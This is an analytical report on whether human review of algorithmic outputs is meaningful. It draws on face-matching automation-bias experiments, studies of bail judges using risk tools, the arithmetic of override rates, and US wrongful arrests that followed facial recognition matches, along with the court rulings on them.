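The rules differ, but they point towards a common test. Review is meaningful if the reviewer is competent, has the relevant information, enough time and the authority to refuse, and actually examines the case. No single rule sets out all five conditions clearly, and some conditions are much easier to prove than others.

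An agency can show that reviewers are competent with training records, and that they have authority with a written policy that lets them reject alerts. The policy may mean little in practice if, for example, a sergeant has to justify every rejection to her inspector but never has to explain an approval, because that gives her a good reason not to use her authority.

The rules are less clear about what information a reviewer needs. The ICO's draft refers to the data and factors on which the decision was based, so a reviewer could comply by reading the software's inputs. The passenger-records judgment goes further by requiring the reviewer to decide whether there is a reasonable suspicion about the particular traveller. Maryland requires evidence from outside the search. In the terms used earlier for bail judges, a reviewer who sees only the system's inputs has no U to contribute and can at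 best catch mistakes in how the software handled X.

These rules give the least attention to time, although the other conditions depend on it. None sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per shift. At the station, careful review of 109 alerts took about nine hours. At 30 seconds each, a trained reviewer with full authority and both photographs on her screen could approve all 109 in under an hour, and much of the paperwork would look the same.

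Actual examination is therefore the hardest condition to prove. The passenger-records judgment and the ICO's draft both require it in every case and call for documentation of the human's part. But none of the rules limits the share of false alerts that reviewers may approve. An agency could measure that share by mixing known false alerts into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they approve.

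## How does automation bias weaken review, and how strong is it in practice?

A reviewer can approve a false alert because two strangers look alike. Automation bias adds to these mistakes when the software's answer changes how alike the faces seem to her or how much evidence she wants before agreeing. Researchers can measure the bias by showing the answer to some people and hiding it from others. In face matching, the bias adds fewer wrong approvals than people make with the answer hidden.

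People are bad at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, write that average accuracy is often only 70 to 80%, and cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better than untrained people. Some specialists, including professional facial examiners, reliably do better. But Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite average error rates of around 30% even for these specialists in simulated searches.

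Candidate lists are particularly hard to review because the software has already picked out the lookalikes. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) describes an experiment by White and colleagues (2015) in which people compared a probe image with eight faces that an algorithm had chosen for their similarity to it. Participants were right less than 70% of the time, and many of their errors were false matches with someone from the same demographic group.

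### Following a wrong flag

Howard and colleagues tested how seeing someone else's answer affects people's judgments of whether two faces match. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and asked them to rate each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group saw only the faces. The other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels contained no useful information. The researchers left out 33 people who had failed on two easy pairs of celebrities.

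When the pictures showed different people, volunteers wrongly called them the same person 19% of the time with no label, 25% with a "same person" label and 17% with a "different people" label. At these rates, reviewers like these would approve about 19 of the 100 false alerts in the station example without knowing the software's answer, and about 25 if they knew it. The six extra approvals are only a rough estimate, because the margins of error for 19% and 25% overlap slightly, but the eight-point gap between the two labels is more certain.

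The labels could have done this by distracting people from the faces, or by changing how much resemblance they required. Howard and colleagues separated these explanations with signal detection theory, which assumes that each pair gives the viewer some impression of similarity and that she answers "same" when the impression passes her personal threshold. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that she calls the same, and F the share of different-person pairs that she calls the same. The function z turns each share into a position on a bell curve. Then:

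sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with either label. Their sensitivity was 1.24 for "same" and 1.38 for "different", with overlapping margins of error. But they accepted a weaker resemblance when the label led them to expect a match, with a threshold of 0.05 for "same" and 0.27 for "different". Training people to compare ears and jawlines might therefore raise their sensitivity without removing the bias.

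A lower threshold also helped volunteers accept true matches. They accepted 72% of same-person pairs labelled "same" and 66% of those labelled "different". If the software is nearly always right, a reviewer who leans towards its answer will make fewer mistakes overall, but she will also approve more of the software's errors, which human review is meant to catch.

The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although the volunteers were more likely to say that they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports a similar effect from the verdict of a fictional "super-recogniser", a person with an exceptional memory for faces, and participants who were good at recognising faces were no less affected. Much of the apparent automation bias in face matching may therefore be a tendency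 to go along with any earlier opinion. If so, a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer is also biased by it, which weakens the two-person check in the EU's AI Act.

Telling people to ignore the software doesn't stop it from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which participants were told to disregard a fictitious algorithm that was right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. They still did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's answer swayed people more when masks made the faces harder to compare. A surveillance image that shows half a face under a cap may have a similar effect, though they didn't test that.

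These experiments probably understate how often reviewers miss real errors. Most of them assigned the wrong answers at random, whereas real software tends to make mistakes on pairs that people also find confusing. Carragher and Hancock, cited by Mueller and colleagues, used the output of a real algorithm and found that people's accuracy on a pair rose and fell with the algorithm's similarity score. When software wrongly picks an innocent person out of millions of photographs, the reviewer is likely to make the same mistake.

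### Missing what the software did not flag

Reviewers can also overlook something because the software gave no warning about it. In the Maryland experiment, volunteers who saw the "different people" label missed more true matches. Similarly, a detective might drop the right suspect after the database fails to return his picture.

That mistake frees a guilty person and doesn't increase the number of false alerts that reviewers approve. But the lack of a warning can also make a false alert seem more credible. Suppose a search program doesn't warn about blurred probe images. A reviewer who assumes it would have rejected an unusable picture may take the candidate list as a sign that the picture is good enough, and stop considering "no decision possible" as an answer.

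A candidate list also gives reviewers no information about anyone who isn't on it. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 people two simulated searches, each with a probe image from a real investigation and three candidates who were presumably all innocent. Participants could answer "none of them", which was the right answer both times, but 74% chose one of the three men in one search and 57% did in the other. There was no comparison group without the software, so we don't know how many would have chosen a man anyway. Participants were also members of the public, and most did badly on an attention check.

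### Anchoring on a score or a rank

Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting too little from it. In one of the two searches, Stewart and Kukucka gave the three candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, and shuffled which face got which score. Participants rated similarity on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 4.21 to the face with the 98, 3.58 to the face with the 90 and 3.20 to the face with the 84.

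The scores did not change whom participants picked. Of the 110 people who chose somebody, 34.5% chose the face with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the lowest. So the experiment shows that a random score can make a face look more like the offender's, but not that it makes people accuse the wrong person. The change in the ratings could still do harm if an agency asks its reviewer to record how closely the faces resemble each other, because an investigator may later cite that opinion in support of the score that helped produce it.

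Position in a list did change decisions in an older fingerprint experiment. As Stewart and Kukucka describe it, Dror and colleagues (2012) searched a fingerprint database and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. As professionals, they presumably knew from experience that the top result was usually the best, so they had more reason to trust the order than volunteers had to trust an unfamiliar score.

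Background information had the largest effect in Stewart and Kukucka's study. In their other search, they randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the crime, and one as a military veteran. Among people who chose somebody, 51.2% picked the man with the convictions, 26.2% the prisoner, and 22.6% the veteran. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants picked the prisoner because they noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the dates. All the faces in this search were Black and all those in the score search were white, so race as well as the kind of information may have contributed to the difference between the two results.

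This matters for police because a mugshot database contains people with arrest records, and many systems show the record next to the face. A record may be a legitimate reason to investigate somebody, but it doesn't help establish whether two pictures show the same man. If the record has already influenced the comparison and the detective then cites it as corroboration, he has counted it twice.

### When errors are rare

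People overlook things they seldom encounter. Wolfe and colleagues showed this for visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, and later experiments found it in face matching. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed 25% of mismatched pairs of faces when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect among professionals.

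In the formula for wrong actions given earlier, the software's error rate and the reviewer's are separate numbers, but this effect links them. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer misses a quarter of those errors, she approves 125. If a better tool produces only 100 wrong outputs per 1,000 and she misses half, she approves 50. The software's errors fall by a factor of five, but the errors she approves fall by a factor of only two and a half.

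The station cameras are different because nearly all their alerts are false. A reviewer there gets used to rejecting alerts, so her likely mistake is to reject one of the nine correct ones. This may be another reason reviewers of European passenger data rejected at least five out of six matches. Rare errors are a bigger danger at an airport passport check, where almost every traveller is the person in the document.

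Mueller and colleagues tested that situation with an actual algorithm instead of invented answers. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of male faces, only 16 of them mismatches. Participants rated each pair without help, then again after seeing the algorithm's output. The output was a similarity score in one experiment, with 54 people, and just "match" or "mismatch" in another, with 56. The algorithm got every pair right, and the researchers had told participants that it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Participants could have scored perfectly by following it every time, but nobody got a perfect score.

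Participants were equally accurate whether they saw a score or only "match" or "mismatch". Those who saw only the label leaned more towards "match" and were too confident about the difficult pairs. A reviewer who sees a score near the threshold at least knows that the pair was difficult for the software.

The algorithm helped with rare mismatches because it could point them out. At a gate, however, the rare errors are the software's own, and it presents each one to the reviewer as a match. An experiment with a perfect algorithm can't measure how many of these errors the reviewer would catch. Carragher and Hancock, whose work Mueller and colleagues summarise, deliberately introduced some errors. Most people improved with the algorithm's help but did far worse than the algorithm alone, because they missed its errors and overturned many of its correct answers. This fits the broader review by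 Vaccaro and colleagues discussed earlier.

### Working under pressure

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people rely on software more when they are hurried. This is probably because comparing two faces takes effort and reading the software's answer takes almost none, so people in a hurry cut back on comparing first. A hurried reviewer may look at every picture and still rely mostly on the software's flag.

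Most of the numbers above come from people who had no deadline. The Maryland volunteers could take as long as they liked, and most finished within 15 minutes, or about a minute per pair. Their 25% is therefore probably too low for a reviewer with a queue. But people without a deadline aren't always careful. The London participants, who earned a fixed fee, made 324 ratings in an average of 22 minutes, or about four seconds each.

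Long candidate lists add to the workload. Stewart and Kukucka cite evidence that accuracy falls as the list gets longer, and note that search systems often return dozens or hundreds of faces. An officer with 200 candidates to review has an obvious reason to start at the top and stop when one looks good enough.

### Who gets the blame

A reviewer may also go along with the software because disagreeing is riskier for her career. If she approves an alert about someone who turns out to be innocent, she can point out that the system flagged him, but she has no such defense if she rejects an alert about someone who turns out to be dangerous.

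A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let p be the chance that an alert is correct, A what it costs her personally to approve a false alert, and R what it costs her to reject a correct one. Approving is the safer choice for her when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × A, which is the same as:

p > A ÷ (A + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad for her, she should approve only alerts that are more likely right than wrong. If rejecting a correct alert is 12 times as bad for her as approving a false one, she should approve any alert with a better than 1 in 13 chance of being correct, or about 7.7%. An average alert in the station example has about an 8% chance, so she would protect herself best by approving all 109 without looking, even though she knows that about 100 are false.

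The best evidence that such consequences affect real decisions comes from Kentucky. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail judges who already saw each defendant's predicted risk. Starting in June 2011, they also saw a recommendation not to set money bail when the risk was below a certain level. The predictions stayed the same, so if judges cared only about information, the recommendation should not have affected their decisions.

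Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, which got no recommendation, before and after the reform. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, and by about 50% in relative terms among cases just below the cut-off. She thinks the recommendation made judges less exposed to blame, because the legislature behind the policy would take some of it if a released defendant committed a crime. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since some judges may have thought they ought to follow what the legislature wanted.

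In Kentucky, this protection from blame led judges to jail fewer people. A face match gives an officer the same protection for an arrest, so the same motive would push a reviewer towards approving the match. Unlike with the other mechanisms, the reviewer may not believe the software. If she has already noticed that the alert is weak and approves it anyway, better pictures or warnings about automation bias won't change her decision.

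### Judges who ignore the tool

Judges often depart from algorithmic recommendations, the opposite of what theories of automation bias predict. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The scores had some influence, as offenders just on the lenient side of the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just on the other side, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they appeared to use the scores less over time.

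Stevenson and Doleac's explanation is that judges had goals besides predicting crime. The tool gave young offenders high scores because young people reoffend more, while judges treated youth as a reason for leniency. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), likewise describes judges departing from the tool systematically, in ways that suggest other goals.

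In another American state, a researcher interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials about a sentencing tool. According to her summary, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges routinely ignored the tool and called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some people didn't know their courtrooms were supposed to be using it.

Randomised trials give a better estimate of a tool's influence, because chance decides which cases come with its advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 bail cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of them, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that calculates risk from age and criminal history. In the rest, the researchers knew the recommendation but the judge did not. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a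 similar trial with 9,855 cases in Utah. The percentages below come from the two papers' published counts and shares. "Release" means release without cash bail.

| | Dane County, tool hidden | Dane County, tool shown | Utah, tool hidden | Utah, tool shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision agreed with the tool | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge imposed harsher terms when the tool favoured release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
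| Judge chose release when the tool favoured harsher terms | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

Showing judges the tool's recommendations raised their agreement with it by about 6 percentage points in both Wisconsin and Utah, although Wisconsin's tool was harsher than the judge and Utah's was much more lenient. Utah judges still rejected nearly three-quarters of the release recommendations they were shown. They decided from paper files, with no hearing and no lawyers present, so courtroom arguments can't explain why they disagreed with the tool.

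The average also doesn't show which advice had an effect. Utah judges moved towards the tool's advice when it favoured release but not when it favoured a harsher decision, which fits Albright's idea that judges value protection from blame when they are lenient. An earlier analysis of preliminary Dane County data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions. It also found some hints that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women, and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky.

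After reviewing this literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on these tools. They also cite a laboratory study in which volunteers changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Their conclusion is reasonable for judges and risk scores, but most of the studies are American and cover only a few tools. Extending it to an officer checking face matches would be a mistake.

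Part of the difference is that a judge sees every defendant and usually has her own view of what bail is for, while a face reviewer sees only the people the software has picked out and often has only two pictures to go on. Unlike a junior analyst, the judge also has a secure position and a tradition of deciding for herself.

Judges who often override a tool aren't necessarily correcting its errors, and may still apply it unfairly. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants with the same scores. In Kentucky, Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation to release, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Researchers call this kind of pattern selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits what they already think.

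### What an override rate can show

Agencies like to report override rates because they are easy to count, but the rate mixes two quantities that should be kept apart:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs overridden) + (share of outputs that are right × share of right outputs overridden)

The Maryland volunteers show how misleading the total can be. When the label said "same person", they rejected 75% of the false matches and 28% of the true ones. Suppose reviewers with exactly those habits check 1,000 matches from tools of different quality, and count every rejection as an override:

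| Share of the tool's matches that are wrong | Override rate | Share of overrides that are correct | False matches approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 73% | 125 |
| 10% | 33% | 23% | 25 |
| 1% | 28% | 3% | 2 or 3 |

The reviewers are equally careful in every row, but the override rate falls by almost half as the tool improves. With the best tool they override 28% of its matches, and nearly all of those overrides are mistakes, though the rate might impress an oversight body. In practice the reviewers would probably become less alert as errors got rarer, so the figures in the bottom row could be quite different.

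Two units can also have the same override rate and very different results. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 out of 1,000 cases and each unit overrides 50, a rate of 5%. A unit that concentrates on the weakest matches might catch 45 of the errors, while one that rejects cases more or less at random will catch two or three.

An agency can change its override rate without changing anyone's decisions. If an immigration detention tool sometimes recommended release and officers detained most of those people anyway, the agency could eliminate those overrides by reprogramming the tool never to recommend release. The officers would then seem to agree with the tool almost all the time, even though they were detaining the same people as before. A fall in the override rate therefore means little unless the agency also says whether the tool has changed.

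The most useful number is the override rate among cases where the tool was wrong, which is 100% minus the share of false alerts that reviewers approved. Calculating it requires finding out which outputs were wrong. With face matches, this is sometimes possible later, for instance when phone records show that the man was in another city. But people investigate approved alerts more than rejected ones, and if an innocent person pleads guilty, the false match may never be discovered.

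With bail, the missing outcomes for jailed defendants make it harder still. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way round part of this problem. A judge makes a mistake by imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved well if released without it, or by releasing someone who goes on to misbehave. The number of people wrongly given bail is the number who would have behaved well, minus those among them whom the judge released. So:

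mistakes = people who would have behaved well − people released who behaved well + people released who misbehaved

Only the first term is unknown. Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without the tool's advice, so that term should be about the same share of cases in both groups, and it cancels out when one group's mistake rate is subtracted from the other's. The trial can therefore show whether the advice changed the mistake rate, but not what the rate was.

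In Dane County, the judge's mistake rate did not change detectably. After seeing the tool's recommendations, the judge agreed with it more often but was no more accurate. The tool alone did worse than the judge, so copying its errors on a large scale should have raised the judge's mistake rate. A small increase could have gone undetected in a trial of this size.

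## Why were people arrested despite rules requiring human checks?

Several people usually handle a face match between the search and the arrest. In the four American cases below, none of these people stopped the arrest of an innocent person, often because each relied on someone else's check and lacked the facts to question it. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, and Florence, Kentucky, had written rules that treated a match as only a lead, while police in Fargo, North Dakota, and Reno, Nevada, had no written policy on face recognition. Much of the detail comes from lawsuits that are still open, so it is one side's account unless police have admitted it.

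### A photo from a fake ID

A woman used false identification to take money from banks around Fargo. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, investigating their own fraud case, ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a face search service with billions of pictures copied from the internet. According to Sottile's CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*, the service identified Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a potential suspect. West Fargo police lacked the evidence to charge anyone, but they shared the result with Fargo police.

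A forger can put anyone's picture on a card, so even a correct software match to the face on this one would not have shown who stood at the bank counter. The banks' surveillance pictures could have, but Fargo's police chief later said the department's detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with those too. Fargo also failed at first to send the pictures to a state intelligence centre whose staff are trained in face recognition. When it eventually did, the centre suggested other potential suspects.

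On 1 July 2025 a judge signed a nationwide warrant for Lipps, and officers arrested her in Tennessee on 14 July. She spent more than three months in jail there before her transfer to North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Her lawyer in North Dakota found bank records showing she was in Tennessee when the crimes took place. The charges ended on 23 December, and she left jail the next day, after 163 days.

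The false match does not explain all of that time. Fargo police say they can't tell whether Tennessee kept her for a probation violation or because she fought extradition. Her lawyers say they have seen an email notifying North Dakota officials of the arrest on the day it happened. The police chief says the county had no easy way to notify his department when someone was in custody on its warrant. So the detectives who could have reconsidered the match may not have known she was in jail.

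Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges that she did not resemble the woman in the surveillance footage and that no bank witness had identified her, according to Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*. In its answer, the city admits that Fargo police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The city denies that the detective presented the match as a positive identification or stopped investigating once he had it. The police chief had earlier acknowledged "a couple of errors" and barred his officers from using West Fargo's system. He also ordered that every face recognition identification go to a commander for monthly review.

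### A photograph of a screen

A "93% match" led to Robert Dillon's arrest after a man tried to get a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. The next morning, an officer watched the surveillance video and photographed the screen with his phone. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the photos were low-resolution, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. The ACLU believes that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with these photos or others just as poor.

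A sergeant there emailed the result to the Jacksonville Beach detective, whose notes mention one name and one score. The ACLU alleges that the sergeant left out the number of other candidates, their scores and any warning about the picture, and that nothing suggests the detective asked. If so, the detective who was supposed to check the match received only one name from a ranked list of lookalikes.

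The detective phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, said he had never been to the town, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to the ACLU, the detective replied that he was convinced, and he never recorded the call in the file.

He then requested a photo line-up. The restaurant's manager had told him that the man was a regular customer, and in January 2024 she picked Dillon's picture out of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later, a search of number-plate readers found no record of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the crime.

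The plate search was fairly weak evidence, since he could have come in another car. The manager's remark was much stronger, because a man who lives five hours away is unlikely to be a regular at a fast-food restaurant. Her familiarity with the man was also the main reason to trust her as a witness, since she had been busy during the incident. The detective could not sensibly rely on that familiarity and ignore that it suggested the man lived nearby.

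After six months without a new entry in the case record, the detective sent a warrant request to the state attorney's office on 31 July 2024, and a judge signed the warrant the next day. The request included the 93% figure and the manager's choice. According to the ACLU, it omitted the plate search, the phone call, the distance and the words "regular customer", so the prosecutor and the judge reviewed the request without most of the evidence against it.

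Dillon spent a night in jail in August. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after his arrest, when his lawyer produced evidence that he was at work on the day of the crime, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*.

Under Jacksonville Beach's general order, face search results were "strictly investigative leads" and officers had to act on "the agency's own identity determination". But the order did not specify what such a determination required or which evidence counted as independent. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably conclude from it that a line-up was enough.

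The agencies gave different accounts of who was responsible. Jacksonville Beach police said that the decision to proceed with a warrant was solely the state attorney's office's. The sheriff of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search, said that he would "probably kick" an officer out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which maintains the database, said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause from a search result alone. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that the Jacksonville sheriff's office declined to discuss the lawsuit.

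### "Investigative tools"

Alain Vizcay Osorio's case began in August 2024, when a man with a Texas driving licence tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence. The teller thought the licence looked fake. The bank's cameras recorded the man's face clearly, so picture quality was not the problem. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news report, gives the fullest account of what followed.

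A detective ran a still from the video through face recognition software, which returned a mugshot of Osorio and a Facebook profile under a different name. For unknown reasons, the detective decided that the profile was Osorio's. In the pictures filed in court, both men were Black and had facial hair, but their head shapes, haircuts and features were different.

In his sworn complaint, the detective wrote that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that the man in it matched the man in the video. The judge could not tell from this that software had suggested the suspect, so had no reason to ask what else connected Osorio to the bank, and issued a warrant. Officers arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he got bail after about two weeks in custody. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May because he could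 show that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man in the video presented the cheque.

Florence police policy said that a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. The detective denies wrongdoing.

Other affidavits have been just as vague. A Louisiana detective who used Clearview AI to identify Randal Quran Reid told the court only that the name came from "a credible source", according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. A detective in Baton Rouge then used that identification to get a second warrant. Anyone comparing the two warrants would have seen two police forces naming the same man, although both relied on one search. Reid, who had never been to Louisiana, spent six days in jail, and the sheriff's office later agreed to pay him $200,000.

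ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* similarly alleges that police hid a face search from the court that issued the warrant for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail on Maryland charges.

### A driving licence against a perfect score

Jason Killinger was arrested without a warrant, although the officer had good evidence of his identity. In September 2023, the face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno flagged Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Guards stopped him and called the police. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Killinger produced several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph. The name on them was different from the banned man's.

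The new officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle the question. The officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the state's motor vehicles department to get a false licence.

Once a customer shows convincing identity documents in a different name from the banned person's, the casino's alert is probably wrong. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of the system's alerts were false, while a former guard put the share at up to half, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. On the director's lower figure, the odds that an alert is right are 9 to 1. If innocent customers nearly always carry genuine documents in their own names, and one banned customer in 100 carries convincing false ones, seeing the documents reduces those odds to 0.09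 to 1. The chance that the alert is right then falls from 90% to about 8%. The one in 100 is a guess, and probably too high for people banned for falling asleep.

The casino system reportedly gave Killinger's match a score of 100%, but that was no reason to discount the documents. The former guard said he had received up to a dozen false alerts a day with that score, some of them for people who looked nothing alike.

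According to the amended complaint, the officer testified in January 2026 that he took full responsibility, that such an arrest required corroboration and that he had none. He also testified that Reno police customarily accepted face matches from reputable businesses. City lawyers' filings suggest that police considered the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked for its help in identifying other suspects.

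The city prosecutor's office later could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man and passed the case to a detective, who watched body-camera footage of both men and saw two different people. Court records show that someone ordered the detective not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. The casino has settled with Killinger, and his lawyers have asked a federal judge to hold the city liable without a trial.

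### Why a line-up repeats the error

The ACLU says that in more than half of the wrongful arrests it has counted, a witness picked the innocent person from a photo line-up after the software had misidentified him. A witness's choice is good evidence only if the witness would rarely pick an innocent suspect, yet it looks to the officer like a second identification.

An honest witness's choice from a line-up can be much weaker evidence of guilt when police found the suspect through a face search than when they found him through a tip. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a witness picks the real offender 70% of the time. If police found an innocent man through a tip about his car, she might pick him 10% of the time, so her choice multiplies the odds of guilt by 70 ÷ 10, or 7. If a face search found him, he is in the line-up because he resembles the offender, and she might pick him 60%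 of the time. Her choice then multiplies the odds by 70 ÷ 60, or about 1.2. Starting from a 10% chance of guilt, her choice raises it to 44% after the tip but to less than 12% after the face search.

The McDonald's manager's confidence is also weak evidence. She was 100% sure the man was Dillon even though she had seen the real man several times, which suggests that the resemblance was close enough to mislead someone who knew his face.

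A second witness does not solve the problem either. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had run the Dillon search, investigated a car theft in 2025 and got an "85 percent match" from face recognition to Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that investigators showed a line-up to the witness and his brother, and that no other investigative steps have come to light. If both had seen the thief, both could have mistaken a lookalike for him. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he had been at work. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, and told a local broadcaster he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office said it was "incorrect to assume" that face recognition had been the deciding factor.

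An officer who compares the two pictures himself adds even less. He has no memory of the offender, and people tend to confuse the same pairs of faces as the software does. In a letter to the Montgomery County police chief about Kimberlee Williams, the ACLU (2026) argues that a face search followed only by such a comparison can never justify an arrest.

Time cards, bank records and phone locations are far better checks because they do not depend on what a person looks like. In several of these cases, defence lawyers found such records within weeks or months of the arrest, so detectives could probably have looked for them before arresting anyone.

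### How many arrests go wrong?

The ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States by July 2026. Its complaint lists 14 since 2019, including Dillon's. It leaves out the arrests of Osorio and Killinger, so at least 16 are publicly known. Biometric Update notes that most of the people arrested are Black.

The true number is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much. Reid had phone records, Richardson had time cards and Osorio had a workplace in another state. A man who spent the evening alone near the crime scene would have no such evidence of his innocence. Even someone who is cleared may never learn that a face search made him a suspect.

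The number of searches is also unknown, so the known cases cannot give an error rate. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be alarming among 1,000 arrests that began with a face match, but much less so among a million. Police could also fairly point out that many searches lead them to the right person.

A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 examined the use of face recognition at 75 police departments, 40 of which provided records. Only 23 departments had records detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated a match, and 15 of those had arrested people without any independent evidence.

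The 15 departments make up 65% of those with usable records, or 20% of all 75. Neither figure is the share of arrests that lacked evidence, since a single such arrest put a department among the 15. The people arrested were not necessarily innocent, and departments that keep good records may differ from those that don't. Still, the investigation shows that police in many places skipped the step meant to catch false matches, and the known wrongful arrests show that skipping it can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

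### A match alone, and a match with a line-up

In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed. He ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable seizures, forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

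A valid-looking warrant normally defeats a claim of false arrest. Diario Judicial explains that an exception applies if the officer obtained the warrant with statements he knew were false or misleading, or made with reckless disregard for the truth, and the rest of his account would not have supported it. In Osorio's case, the rest described the crime but not who committed it. Only the pair of pictures and the phrase about investigative tools linked Osorio to the crime.

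The detective also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no court had previously ruled that relying entirely on face recognition was unconstitutional. Meredith answered that existing precedents already barred arrests based on unreliable evidence or recklessly false statements, and that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem even without those precedents. He compared the detective to an officer who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by until it identifies one as a robber. Face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, he wrote, but trusting either without question is much the same mistake.

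The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. The detective could still regain his immunity if evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. The ruling is also one trial judge's decision, and other courts are free to reject it.

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking and held her for about 10 hours. A face search of petrol station video had produced her name, and the victim had then picked her picture from a line-up. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not been immediately aware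 of evidence that would have ruled her out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said he planned to appeal.

The two decisions can both be right under current law. Levy ruled after the sides had gathered evidence, and her case included a victim's identification and no finding that the officer had misled the magistrate. But a detective who reads the Osorio ruling and adds a line-up to every face match would strengthen his legal position while learning very little more about whether he has the right person.

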